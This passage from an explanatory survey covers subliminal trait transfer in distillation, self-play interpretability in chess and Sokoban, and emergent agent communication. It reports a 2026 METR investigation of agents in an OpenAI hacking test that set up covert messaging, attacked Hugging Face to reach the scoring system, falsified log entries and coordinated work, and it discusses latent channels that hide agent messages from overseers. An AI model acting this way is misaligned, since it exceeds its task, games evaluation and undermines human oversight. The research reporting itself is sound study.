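The effect also seems to depend on a few positions in each list. Schrodi and colleagues traced it to "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different preferences would write different digits. Training on these positions alone preserved the effect, and leaving them out weakened it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each token became when the teacher had the preference. In an average list from a teacher that preferred owls, five tokens accounted for about 67% of the total difference.

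Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to how the student processes the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. When they applied the LoRA correction only at that word, most of the preference for cats or eagles remained. Very little remained when they applied it everywhere except at that word. The student had apparently learned to produce the teacher's digits in conversations that begin by calling it Qwen, and picked up the animal preference in the process.

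Unsafe habits can pass from teacher to student in the same way as harmless preferences for animals. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that agents picked up a teacher's unsafe habits, such as trying a command that changes file permissions first, from task runs that had been limited to safe tasks and filtered for keywords. In image-and-text models, *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that some animal preferences barely passed on even though the teacher held all six strongly, so the strength of a trait in the teacher doesn't reliably predict whether the student will pick it up.

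### What a reader of the training data could have noticed

The filter had already removed the animal names, stray words and badly formatted answers that someone reading the 10,000 lists would have noticed. A patient reader who compared the lists with ones the same model produced without the instruction might have found that certain numbers were slightly too common, but could not have connected those numbers with wolves from the lists alone.

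The filter can miss even more when the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, because these may include words that never appear in the text. *Beyond Owls* (2026) removed digits, number words and task-related words from both the text and the probabilities, but the students still picked up some of a numerical skill the teacher had learned.

Researchers can see more of the signal when they have access to the model. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) gave teachers a preference by adding a fixed vector to their activations. They then computed how training on the resulting data would change a model, and found that the changes correlated with the vector. This could become a way to audit data, but the auditor would need to choose a trait to test for and have its vector. Measuring divergence tokens has the same limitation, because it compares the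 teacher with and without a known preference.

Questioning the student is simpler, but it can also mislead. At rank 32, a tester who left out the system prompt would have found that 12.9% of answers mentioned wolves, not far above the 8.9% before training. The tester would probably have passed a model that mentioned wolves half the time in ordinary use.

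## What do agents learn by playing against each other, and can people understand it?

In *self-play*, an agent trains in games against copies or earlier versions of itself. It learns without human demonstrations or a teacher model, so people can't trace a strange move back to either one. Chess is a good test of whether people can still understand such an agent, because players have spent centuries naming the ideas behind good moves, and researchers can check whether a self-taught network has learned the same ideas.

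### How AlphaZero trains itself

According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the Go program AlphaGo first learned from databases of games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which starts with random weights and the rules of the game, extended the method to chess and shogi (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

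AlphaZero's network takes a board position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s).

The list p gives a probability for each legal move, and v is the expected result, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. Before each move, *Monte Carlo tree search* explores possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that led to good positions in earlier simulations and that it has not tried often. The share of simulations that began with each move gives a second list of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it takes into account the moves that could follow.

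Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself, using the search to choose moves for both sides.
2. It stores each position with the search's probabilities π and the game's final result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
3. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖².
4. The updated network guides the search in the next games.

The first term of the loss is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large.

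Suppose the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first move captures a pawn, but the search shows that it loses the queen soon afterwards. Of 800 simulations, 160 begin with the capture, 560 with the second move and 80 with the third, so π = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The second term of the loss is then about 1.18, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched π. If the network predicted v = 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term would add (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. After training on many such positions, the network will tend to give the better move a higher probability before any search. The next search can then use its simulations to explore further along the promising lines.

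Training the network on the search's output is close to behaviour cloning with the search as the demonstrator, except that the network learns from the probability the search assigns to each move instead of from one chosen move. The search also labels positions that the program itself has reached, as the expert does in DAgger, so errors are less likely to compound.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion program, after four hours of training. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and another 64 to train the networks. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network focused the search on more promising moves.

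### An opponent that keeps up

A player learns little from a game if the result is never in doubt. If a player wins with probability q and there are no draws, the variance of the result is proportional to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an even match but about 0.01 for a player who wins 99% of the time. A beginner that always loses to a grandmaster learns equally little about which of its moves were better. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so games stay close as the standard of play rises, and nobody has to arrange the lessons in order of difficulty.

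Self-play works less well when strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper and scissors. An agent may then learn to beat its current opponent with a strategy that loses to one it has already abandoned. Some methods therefore train each new agent against a mixture of earlier ones. In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) note that such circles are common in competitive games, and that self-play methods with neural networks perform well despite having no guarantees. Self-play can still leave weaknesses, and opponents have found ways to beat superhuman Go programs.

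Competition can also produce behaviour that is not directly rewarded. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters out of several boxes. The shelters made the seekers' old strategy useless, so the seekers learned to use ramps to get over obstacles. The researchers counted six such phases, each of which forced the other team to adapt.

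Someone who has watched the whole training sequence can see fairly easily that a seeker moves a ramp to get over a wall the hiders have learned to build. Someone who saw only the finished agents might not realise that the seekers learned to do this in response to an earlier strategy.

### Strategies without a human example

AlphaZero's training rewards winning in any style, so chance may decide between two equally good strategies. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found an example in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* by training the system four times from different random weights and comparing Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez, an opening that people have analysed for centuries. Two of the networks gave about 90% of the probability to a knight move known as the Berlin defence. The other two gave it less than 8%, and gave 86% and 89% to a small pawn move. The two replies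 are about equally good according to chess theory, so whether a particular AlphaZero plays the Berlin depends partly on the random numbers it started with.

AlphaZero's first moves as White also became less varied as it trained, whereas those of human players became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits, with an even choice among all 20 legal first moves giving log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. AlphaZero began there and narrowed its choice to about 3 bits. Recorded human games rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is rough, because the training procedure adds noise to AlphaZero's moves and few early human games survive.

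In a competitive game, an arbitrary preference between two options does little harm if both are sound. It matters more when agents have to cooperate, because partners trained together may settle on conventions that nobody else uses.

### Self-play with language models

Researchers have begun to train language models in similar ways. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model plays two-player language games against itself, where one player's gain is the other's loss. This training improved its results on reasoning tests unrelated to the games. Training against a fixed opponent failed, while self-play kept producing improvements. The curriculum argument predicts this, because a model can learn to exploit a fixed opponent's habits and then has nothing more to gain.

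*Absolute Zero* (2025) replaces the game with problems that the model sets for itself and a computer marks, so people don't have to do either. The model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the correct output. If the program doubles a number and adds one, and the input is 3, the output is 7. The model then solves three kinds of problem: predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, and working out the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The computer rejects programs that don't run, are unsafe or give different answers for the same input.

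Both systems start from a language model already trained on a large amount of human writing, whereas AlphaZero starts from scratch. Their strategies are therefore more influenced by human writing, which makes it harder to tell what self-play has added. A clever argument in a language game might be something the model discovered through self-play or something it absorbed from its original training data.

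### When human chess ideas appear

McGrath and colleagues looked for more than 100 human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple concept assigns 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated ones, such as king safety, came from formulas in Stockfish.

They saved the network at many points during a million training steps and fitted linear probes to each of its 20 layers, using about 100,000 positions from human games for most concepts. A penalty pushed most of each probe's weights to zero, to limit how much of the concept the probe itself could compute. As a control, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board. If the control probes had done equally well, the network's calculations would have added nothing.

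Many concepts became much easier to read after about 32,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, probes from the tenth layer onwards explained over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Other concepts, especially those about pawns, remained hard to read. This may be partly because the penalty limits each probe to a few weights, which can't cover all the squares where pawns stand.

In all 12 cases where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was far too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula leaves such captures for its search to resolve, while AlphaZero's network seems to take them into account immediately. These errors therefore probably reflect a difference between the two programs rather than noise.

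The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's estimate v from a weighted sum of several concepts. Early in training, the number and value of the pieces mattered most. King safety, threats and the freedom of pieces to move became important from about 32,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between versions of the network from different stages of training. He saw much the same order, though he had not yet seen the other results. He thought the network valued pieces only crudely after 16,000 steps and well by 32,000, and that the main advance by 64,000 was in judging king safety.

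### Teaching a machine's ideas to grandmasters

These probes could find only concepts that people had already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new ones. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, assuming that these positions involved something it had learned only recently. For each position, they compared the continuation the search chose with ones it rejected.

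A concept, in their method, is a direction in the network's activations. If z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activations at step t of a chosen and a rejected continuation, the computer looks for a vector w that satisfies

w · z_t⁺ ≥ w · z_t⁻ at every step t,

with the sum of the absolute values in w as small as possible. (A working version needs a margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy the condition.) Some concepts concern things that AlphaZero avoids, and for those the inequality points the other way.

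This produces many vectors that apply to only one position or restate familiar ideas, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Can another network learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's test positions. They trained it on examples of the concept and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
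- **Is it new?** They tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in the activations for AlphaZero's own games, and again from those for human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1% of what was left.

The second filter provides indirect evidence of novelty, because it compares AlphaZero's activations for two sets of positions and doesn't measure what the human players were thinking. A grandmaster might know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

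Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all leading grandmasters, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then did new puzzles on the same concepts. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move. The paper does not identify which player had which score.

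| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are based on 12 puzzles per test for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the calculations and 24 of 52 afterwards. The fourth player improved by just one puzzle.

All four grandmasters improved, but the cause is uncertain. The new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the gains could also have come partly from getting used to its general style, such as its tendency to give up material for space. Schut and colleagues did include that comparison when they taught the student network, and found that examples of a concept helped more than random positions did.

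One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves its bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats to a square it could have reached directly. The extra move lures the pawn forward, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, that weakness later makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. The grandmaster moved the bishop directly to its final square. After seeing AlphaZero's calculation, the grandmaster called the detour clever and explained how the advanced pawn would harm Black's position. The grandmaster solved none of the four initial puzzles on this concept but, after studying them, solved two of four new ones.

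One grandmaster did not learn another concept, playing for space while a pawn behind. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this theme but missed it in a later one. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

The grandmasters could explain individual moves well, but nobody produced a short definition of a concept that another player could apply without the examples. The researchers mapped each new concept's connections to familiar ones, such as space and recapture, which helps describe the concept without defining it. People may pass on much of their chess knowledge through examples too, since students learn from sets of puzzles on a theme.

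### Being readable and being used

A probe can detect threats to the queen even if those threats don't influence the move, and it might instead be detecting something that usually accompanies them. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe their results as correlations. Their formula for predicting v doesn't solve these problems, because a concept can predict the network's estimate without the network using it in the calculation.

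To find out whether a chess network uses a concept, researchers have to change that concept and see whether the network's move changes. They can edit the board, but chess concepts depend on one another, so it is hard to change just one. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers can instead change the network's activations directly, but this can put the network into a state that no real position would produce, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally plays.

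Schut and colleagues made such a change for familiar concepts. They shifted AlphaZero's activations slightly towards a concept's vector and gave it puzzles on that theme, using 100 positions per theme. It solved more of them than without the shift, and the improvement was greatest for the vectors that had done best at recognising their theme in new positions. This is reasonable evidence that the network uses those themes. They didn't report the same test for the new concepts they taught to the grandmasters. Those concepts' vectors separate the lines AlphaZero chose from lines it rejected, but whether they helped cause the choice remains untested.

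### A network that looks ahead

A chess program with a search looks ahead because programmers wrote the search to do that. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the neural network also looks ahead on its own. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero, with its search switched off. The network still plays strongly, though it processes each position only once before it outputs a move. It might be relying on patterns that usually signal a good move, or working out what will happen next.

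This version of Leela was trained to predict an earlier model's searches rather than on its own games, so it learned the results of self-play by imitation.

Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only if the player has foreseen the rook move. Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check whether those for h4 affected its choice of the knight move.

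They used *activation injection*, often called activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those recorded in another situation:

1. Change one small detail of the position so that Leela prefers a different move, while the weaker network hardly reacts.
2. Record Leela's activations for the changed position.
3. Run Leela on the original position, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with the recorded ones.
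4. Measure how much the probability of the correct first move falls.

When they did this in the tenth layer to the square where the third move would land, the effect was large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. (The third move is the player's second, because the count includes the opponent's reply.) For comparison, they looked at the other squares, leaving out the changed square and the first move's destination because those would obviously matter. The most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle would on average have lowered 50% only to about 37%.

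The researchers also found one way this information reaches the decision. Leela passes information between squares using numbers called attention weights, about 1.5 million for each position. One of these weights carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting that weight to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

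A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. This alone would show only that the move can be read from the network's internal activity, but together with the injections it is strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in these puzzles. The researchers chose positions that are hard to solve by instinct, so we can't tell from these results how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game.

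*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended earlier work and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Leela also considers alternative lines to some extent, but its look-ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

Leela's look-ahead doesn't always decide its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, for which Leela's final output gives the solution too little probability. The paper concludes that the look-ahead still works on these puzzles, but learned priors, which are general tendencies to favour certain moves, override it. If so, someone who found the winning line in Leela's activations and reported it as the network's plan would be wrong about the move that followed.

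### Plans on a Sokoban board

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The game has no opponent and so no self-play, but an agent can learn it from reward alone, without human examples. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied such an agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Its designers gave it no search procedure or world model.

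The researchers defined an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result guide what it does. They tested these parts separately. For each square of the 8-by-8 board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The probes did far better when given the agent's activations than when given the raw board, even though the simplest ones had only 160 adjustable numbers.

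When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. They could watch the agent build these routes forwards from a box and backwards from a target. In one example, the agent began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. This is evidence that the agent evaluates routes, though it depends on how people interpret selected examples.

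Bush and colleagues then changed the activations that represented the plan, and the agent formed and carried out the plan they had chosen. The arrows therefore correspond to something that guides its behaviour. They are very useful for explaining why the agent is walking away from a box, because they show the route on the board before the agent takes it.

The agent's plans are unusually easy to read in Sokoban because its activations have the same layout as the board, and the researchers could guess in advance that plans would be made up of pushes and steps. Even so, the displayed plans sometimes lack an arrow that the solution needs. The agent may not have worked out that move yet, or it may represent the move in a form that the probe can't read.

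## Can people follow what agents tell each other?

Agents that have to cooperate often do better if they can exchange messages. In research on *emergent communication*, agents start with symbols that have no meaning and share a reward when they succeed at a task. They develop a code because using it raises the reward. An observer can record every symbol and still not know what any of them means.

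### Two eggs and two symbols

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case, now called a signalling game. A speaker sees an egg, which is equally likely to be brown or white, and sends one of two symbols, x or y. A listener sees only the symbol and has to name the egg's colour. Both agents get 1 point if the answer is right and nothing otherwise.

Let p be the probability that the speaker sends x for a brown egg, and q the probability that it sends x for a white one. Let r be the probability that the listener answers "brown" after x, and s the probability that it does so after y. Their chance of success is

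½ + ½ (p − q)(r − s).

If either agent ignores what it sees, one of the differences is zero and the pair does no better than guessing. Two codes succeed every time. In one, x stands for brown and y for white, so both differences are 1 and their product is 1. The other code reverses the symbols, so both differences are −1 and their product is still 1.

The random starting weights determine which code the pair learns. Suppose they give p = 0.52, r = 0.53 and q = s = 0.50. The pair succeeds 50.03% of the time, barely better than guessing. But because r is above s, the speaker succeeds slightly more often by sending x for brown eggs, so training raises p. That makes "brown" a better answer to x, so training also raises r, and p − q and r − s grow together. If both differences had started slightly negative, the same process would have led to the opposite code.

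Nothing changes if the symbols are the English words "brown" and "white". Nothing in an untrained network favors the usual meanings, and a code in which "white" stands for brown eggs gets the same reward. Someone reading the log of that code as ordinary English would be wrong about every egg, and so would a listener from another training run that had settled on the opposite code.

The two agents need a common interest for this to work. According to the survey *Emergent Language* (2024), meaningful communication might emerge in cooperative settings but not in fully competitive or manipulative ones. If the listener lost a point whenever the speaker gained one, it would do best to ignore the speaker's symbols.

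### Hints that only a training partner understands

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They use each other's hints about colour and rank to play cards in the right order and complete five stacks, one for each colour. A perfect score is 25. Players who use up their three fuse tokens through mistakes score 0.

Agents trained by self-play can reach superhuman scores in Hanabi, partly by using private conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. A partner who didn't know the convention would think the hint was about which cards are blue, and might play the wrong one.

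Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a training method that discourages such conventions. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. Agents trained separately usually settle on different ones. Strangers who each choose at random among the nine match only one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. If both chose the tenth lever they would score 0.9, and it is the only lever they can both identify without agreeing on it beforehand.

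Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected score J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises

E_φ J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as swapping two of the equal levers. In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 5! = 120 ways of exchanging the five colours, and during training each agent sees the cards under its own random exchange. What one agent sends as "blue" may reach the other as "green", so a special meaning for blue stops being useful.

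Hu and colleagues report that the resulting agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with independently trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with human players. However, the method removes only conventions that depend on the relabelled features. A rule that any colour hint means "play the leftmost card" would still work however the colours were swapped, and a human partner would still have to learn it. Other-Play also cannot help in the egg game, because swapping the symbols turns each perfect code into the other. Any code then succeeds half the time on average, the same as guessing.

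Other-Play also requires a list of the game's symmetries. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out that these are computationally hard to find. They avoid the list by training a series of agents, each of which learns the best reply to the agent one level below, and report competitive results with unfamiliar partners, including a bot that plays like a person. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns the symmetries instead. Policies trained with 11 of these averaged 23.59 points in Hanabi, though they were paired with transformed copies of themselves, not unfamiliar partners.

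### Why a successful code need not resemble language

Human languages have reusable parts. Someone who knows the words "white" and "cup" can describe a white cup without having seen one before. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tested whether agents develop such parts without help.

Their game has 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four line styles. One agent, the answerer, sees an object. The other, the questioner, must identify two of its properties, such as colour and shape, by exchanging single symbols over two rounds. Both agents earn a reward of 1 if the questioner gets both properties right and lose 10 otherwise. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

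With 64 symbols each, the agents solved every training example, but the answerer mostly ignored the questions. It gave each object its own pairs of symbols. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. No part of this code meant "red", so the agents had no agreed way to describe a new combination of properties. They got both properties right for only 25.6% of the unseen objects.

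A smaller vocabulary wasn't enough to change this. Kottur and colleagues gave the questioner three symbols, enough for one per kind of property, and the answerer twelve, enough for one per value. A person would probably use them that way, but the questioner used its first symbol to name a pair of properties. The answerer spread its reply over both rounds, so its second symbol meant nothing without the first.

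Reusable parts appeared only when the researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Two answers then allowed 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, the number needed for two properties with four values each. Because the answerer couldn't tell the rounds apart, its answer to a given question had to mean the same in both. The questioner asked for shape with Y and colour with X, and the answer 1 meant "triangle" after Y and "blue" after X. Success on unseen objects rose to 74.4%, and a person could read the whole code from a small table.

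All three codes earned perfect scores in training, so the reward gave the agents no reason to make their code readable. The researchers got a readable one by removing the alternatives. Other codes may be harder to describe. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) warns that they can differ radically from human language or have no organisation, so linguists' usual methods may not apply to them.

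### Facebook's negotiating bots

*Deal or No Deal?* (2017) describes how researchers collected a large set of negotiations between people, then trained agents to negotiate in natural language. The agents became much better at it when trained to get good deals instead of only imitating what a person would probably say. For future work, the paper proposes more varied wording "without diverging from human language". The project was more ordinary than the story that spread about it that year, which claimed that Facebook had switched off two bots because they had invented a secret language.

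So the researchers treated divergence from English as a fault to avoid. As the egg game shows, a reward for good deals doesn't penalise odd grammar or new meanings, so agents that start with English can drift away from it when changes in wording help them or do no harm. An unreadable exchange is a problem for anyone supervising the agents, but it isn't evidence that they are hiding something.

### Testing whether a message has any effect

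Researchers who try to decode agents' messages usually look for patterns, such as a symbol that appears whenever the speaker is about to turn left. But a message can follow a clear pattern and have no effect on the receiver. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *positive signalling*, in which an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, in which messages change what the receiver does.

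The researchers trained pairs of agents on simple games. In each round, the agents saw a new table of payoffs, exchanged messages and chose their actions. In games with two actions, one agent appeared to announce its next move. The mutual information between an agent's message and its own action, which would be zero if the two were independent, was 0.202.

Then they trained new pairs in which a random symbol replaced every message before it arrived, so the messages could no longer help anyone. The measure was still 0.198. The relationship came from the network's design. The same layers fed both the action and the message, so activations that separated situations by the best action also influenced the choice of symbol. When separate networks produced the actions and the messages, the measure fell to 0.028.

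To test directly whether the receiver was listening, Lowe and colleagues kept the game fixed, tried each possible message in turn and measured how much the receiver's action probabilities changed. This follows the same logic as the activation injections in the chess network. The message made practically no difference in 89.3% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. The receiver could predict the other agent's move about as well from the payoff table alone.

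Researchers have to choose the replacement messages carefully, because deleting all messages can make a network fail just because it has never received an empty one. The test should also compare messages within the same situation. An agent that uses messages well may turn left after hearing "I'm going left" in one game and right in another, and these reactions can cancel out in an average over all games.

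### Passing on internal states instead of words

Most language-model agents exchange text that people can read, but text is slow and carries limited information. The sending model has to write it one token at a time, and the receiving model has to process every token. Two methods from 2025 skip the text and pass on some of the numbers the sending model computed.

As a language model reads, each of its attention layers computes a *key* and a *value*, both lists of numbers, for every token. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to measure how relevant each earlier token is, then adds up the values, weighted by relevance. It stores the keys and values in a *KV cache* to avoid computing them again, so the cache serves as a working memory of everything the model has read and written so far.

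*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) transforms one model's cache before merging it with another's, because different models represent the same text with different numbers. The paper reports better performance and efficiency than when models communicate in text, across various tasks and pairs of models. LatentMAS, the system in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), needs no extra training. Its agents do their intermediate reasoning in internal states instead of writing it out, and each passes its working memory to the next. The paper reports higher accuracy, fewer tokens and faster output than both single models and groups of agents that communicate in text.

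An internal state has room for far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while an internal state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. Much of that space may hold nothing useful, but the receiver can get information that the sender would have lost by choosing a single word, such as how close the second-best word came to being chosen.

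The disadvantage is that people can no longer read what the agents send each other. An engineer can save every number that passes between them, but can't skim the file for a suspicious instruction. A linear probe finds only the information someone thought to look for, and a model asked to translate the numbers into words might leave something out. The engineer could still test whether a cache affects the receiver's answer by swapping in one from another conversation, as Lowe and colleagues did with symbols, but this wouldn't reveal what the cache contains.

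### Reconstructing an exchange of 70,000 messages

Even a record in words can be hard to follow. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reconstructs what happened. METR agreed on the questions with OpenAI, and its investigators spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the period the investigation would cover and could redact non-public information from the published report.

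Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Most messages were abbreviated English with underscores between the words. One of the first, from an agent that considered its task impossible, ended with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent was asking for help because nothing in the program it was examining used the faulty part's output. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. METR suggests that they shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, they were in much the same position as self-play partners in Hanabi.

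The investigators didn't have that context. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. "Poisoned" described an agent that had seen the answer to its task in a way it expected the scoring system to punish. METR could not work out what two of the phrases in another message meant.

The agents also developed new conventions during the exchange. They used HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared work. Two agents separately introduced personal mailboxes. Nobody used the first, but other agents copied the second. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. People could follow these developments because the agents explained many of them in words.

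METR had good evidence about who wrote what. It had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their written reasoning. By tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to these records, it estimated that the records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Some exchanges took place elsewhere, and about 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsified entries METR found were obvious small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

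The amount of material was a larger problem. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read and analyze them. These agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

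### What the record shows about motives

One of these analyses covered 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. It listed every reason that appeared in each agent's written reasoning:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
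| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to work on | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scoring system for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely and notes that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear plan for how the attack would help and were looking for anything useful.

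The interest in scoring is still the best-supported part of the account, because the agents' messages and joint projects both suggest it. It also helps explain why the agents carried out the attack when they had already found answers that would have passed. They assumed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained those answers, but OpenAI had not included such a check. Someone who saw only the attack could hardly have guessed that the agents had made this mistake.

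The written reasoning also showed that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One noted this but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Reasoning about how to avoid detection by people was rare and weak in the records, but METR cautions that its searches could have missed stronger examples. Separately, written reasoning may not fully reveal what drives a model's behaviour.

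It is harder to say how much the agents influenced each other. Ferrarotti and colleagues point out that causes are hard to isolate in such groups. METR could sometimes follow an assignment from one agent to the next. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain why they accepted such assignments, but the investigation did not cover their training.

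When an agent joined the attack after receiving an assignment, the assignment wasn't necessarily the cause. The agent might have joined anyway after reading about the attack. The direct test would be to return the agent to the moment before it read the message, change the message and see what the agent does. METR couldn't run this test on about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated their model after the incident.

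## Why can the reasons not be read off the network or its demonstrations?

METR could work from the agents' own words, but a robot policy trained by behaviour cloning usually leaves only its weights, its activations and the recordings it learned from, none of which contain a stated reason for its decisions.

### Equations with names and weights without them

In a hand-written controller, a programmer chose what every symbol means. A simple rule for moving a gripper to an egg is

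v = k(x_egg − x_gripper),

where v is the gripper's speed to the right and k is a constant. If the gripper is 1 cm to the left of the egg and k is 2 per second, it moves right at 2 cm per second. When the arm goes the wrong way, an engineer can check each quantity in turn. Perhaps the camera software put the egg in the wrong place, or someone entered k with the wrong sign. Larger controllers can surprise the people who wrote them, but their parts still have names.

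π0 has no symbol for the egg's position. Its training gave no credit for keeping one piece of information in one place, so the position may be spread over thousands of activations that also vary with other things.

### Three features in two dimensions

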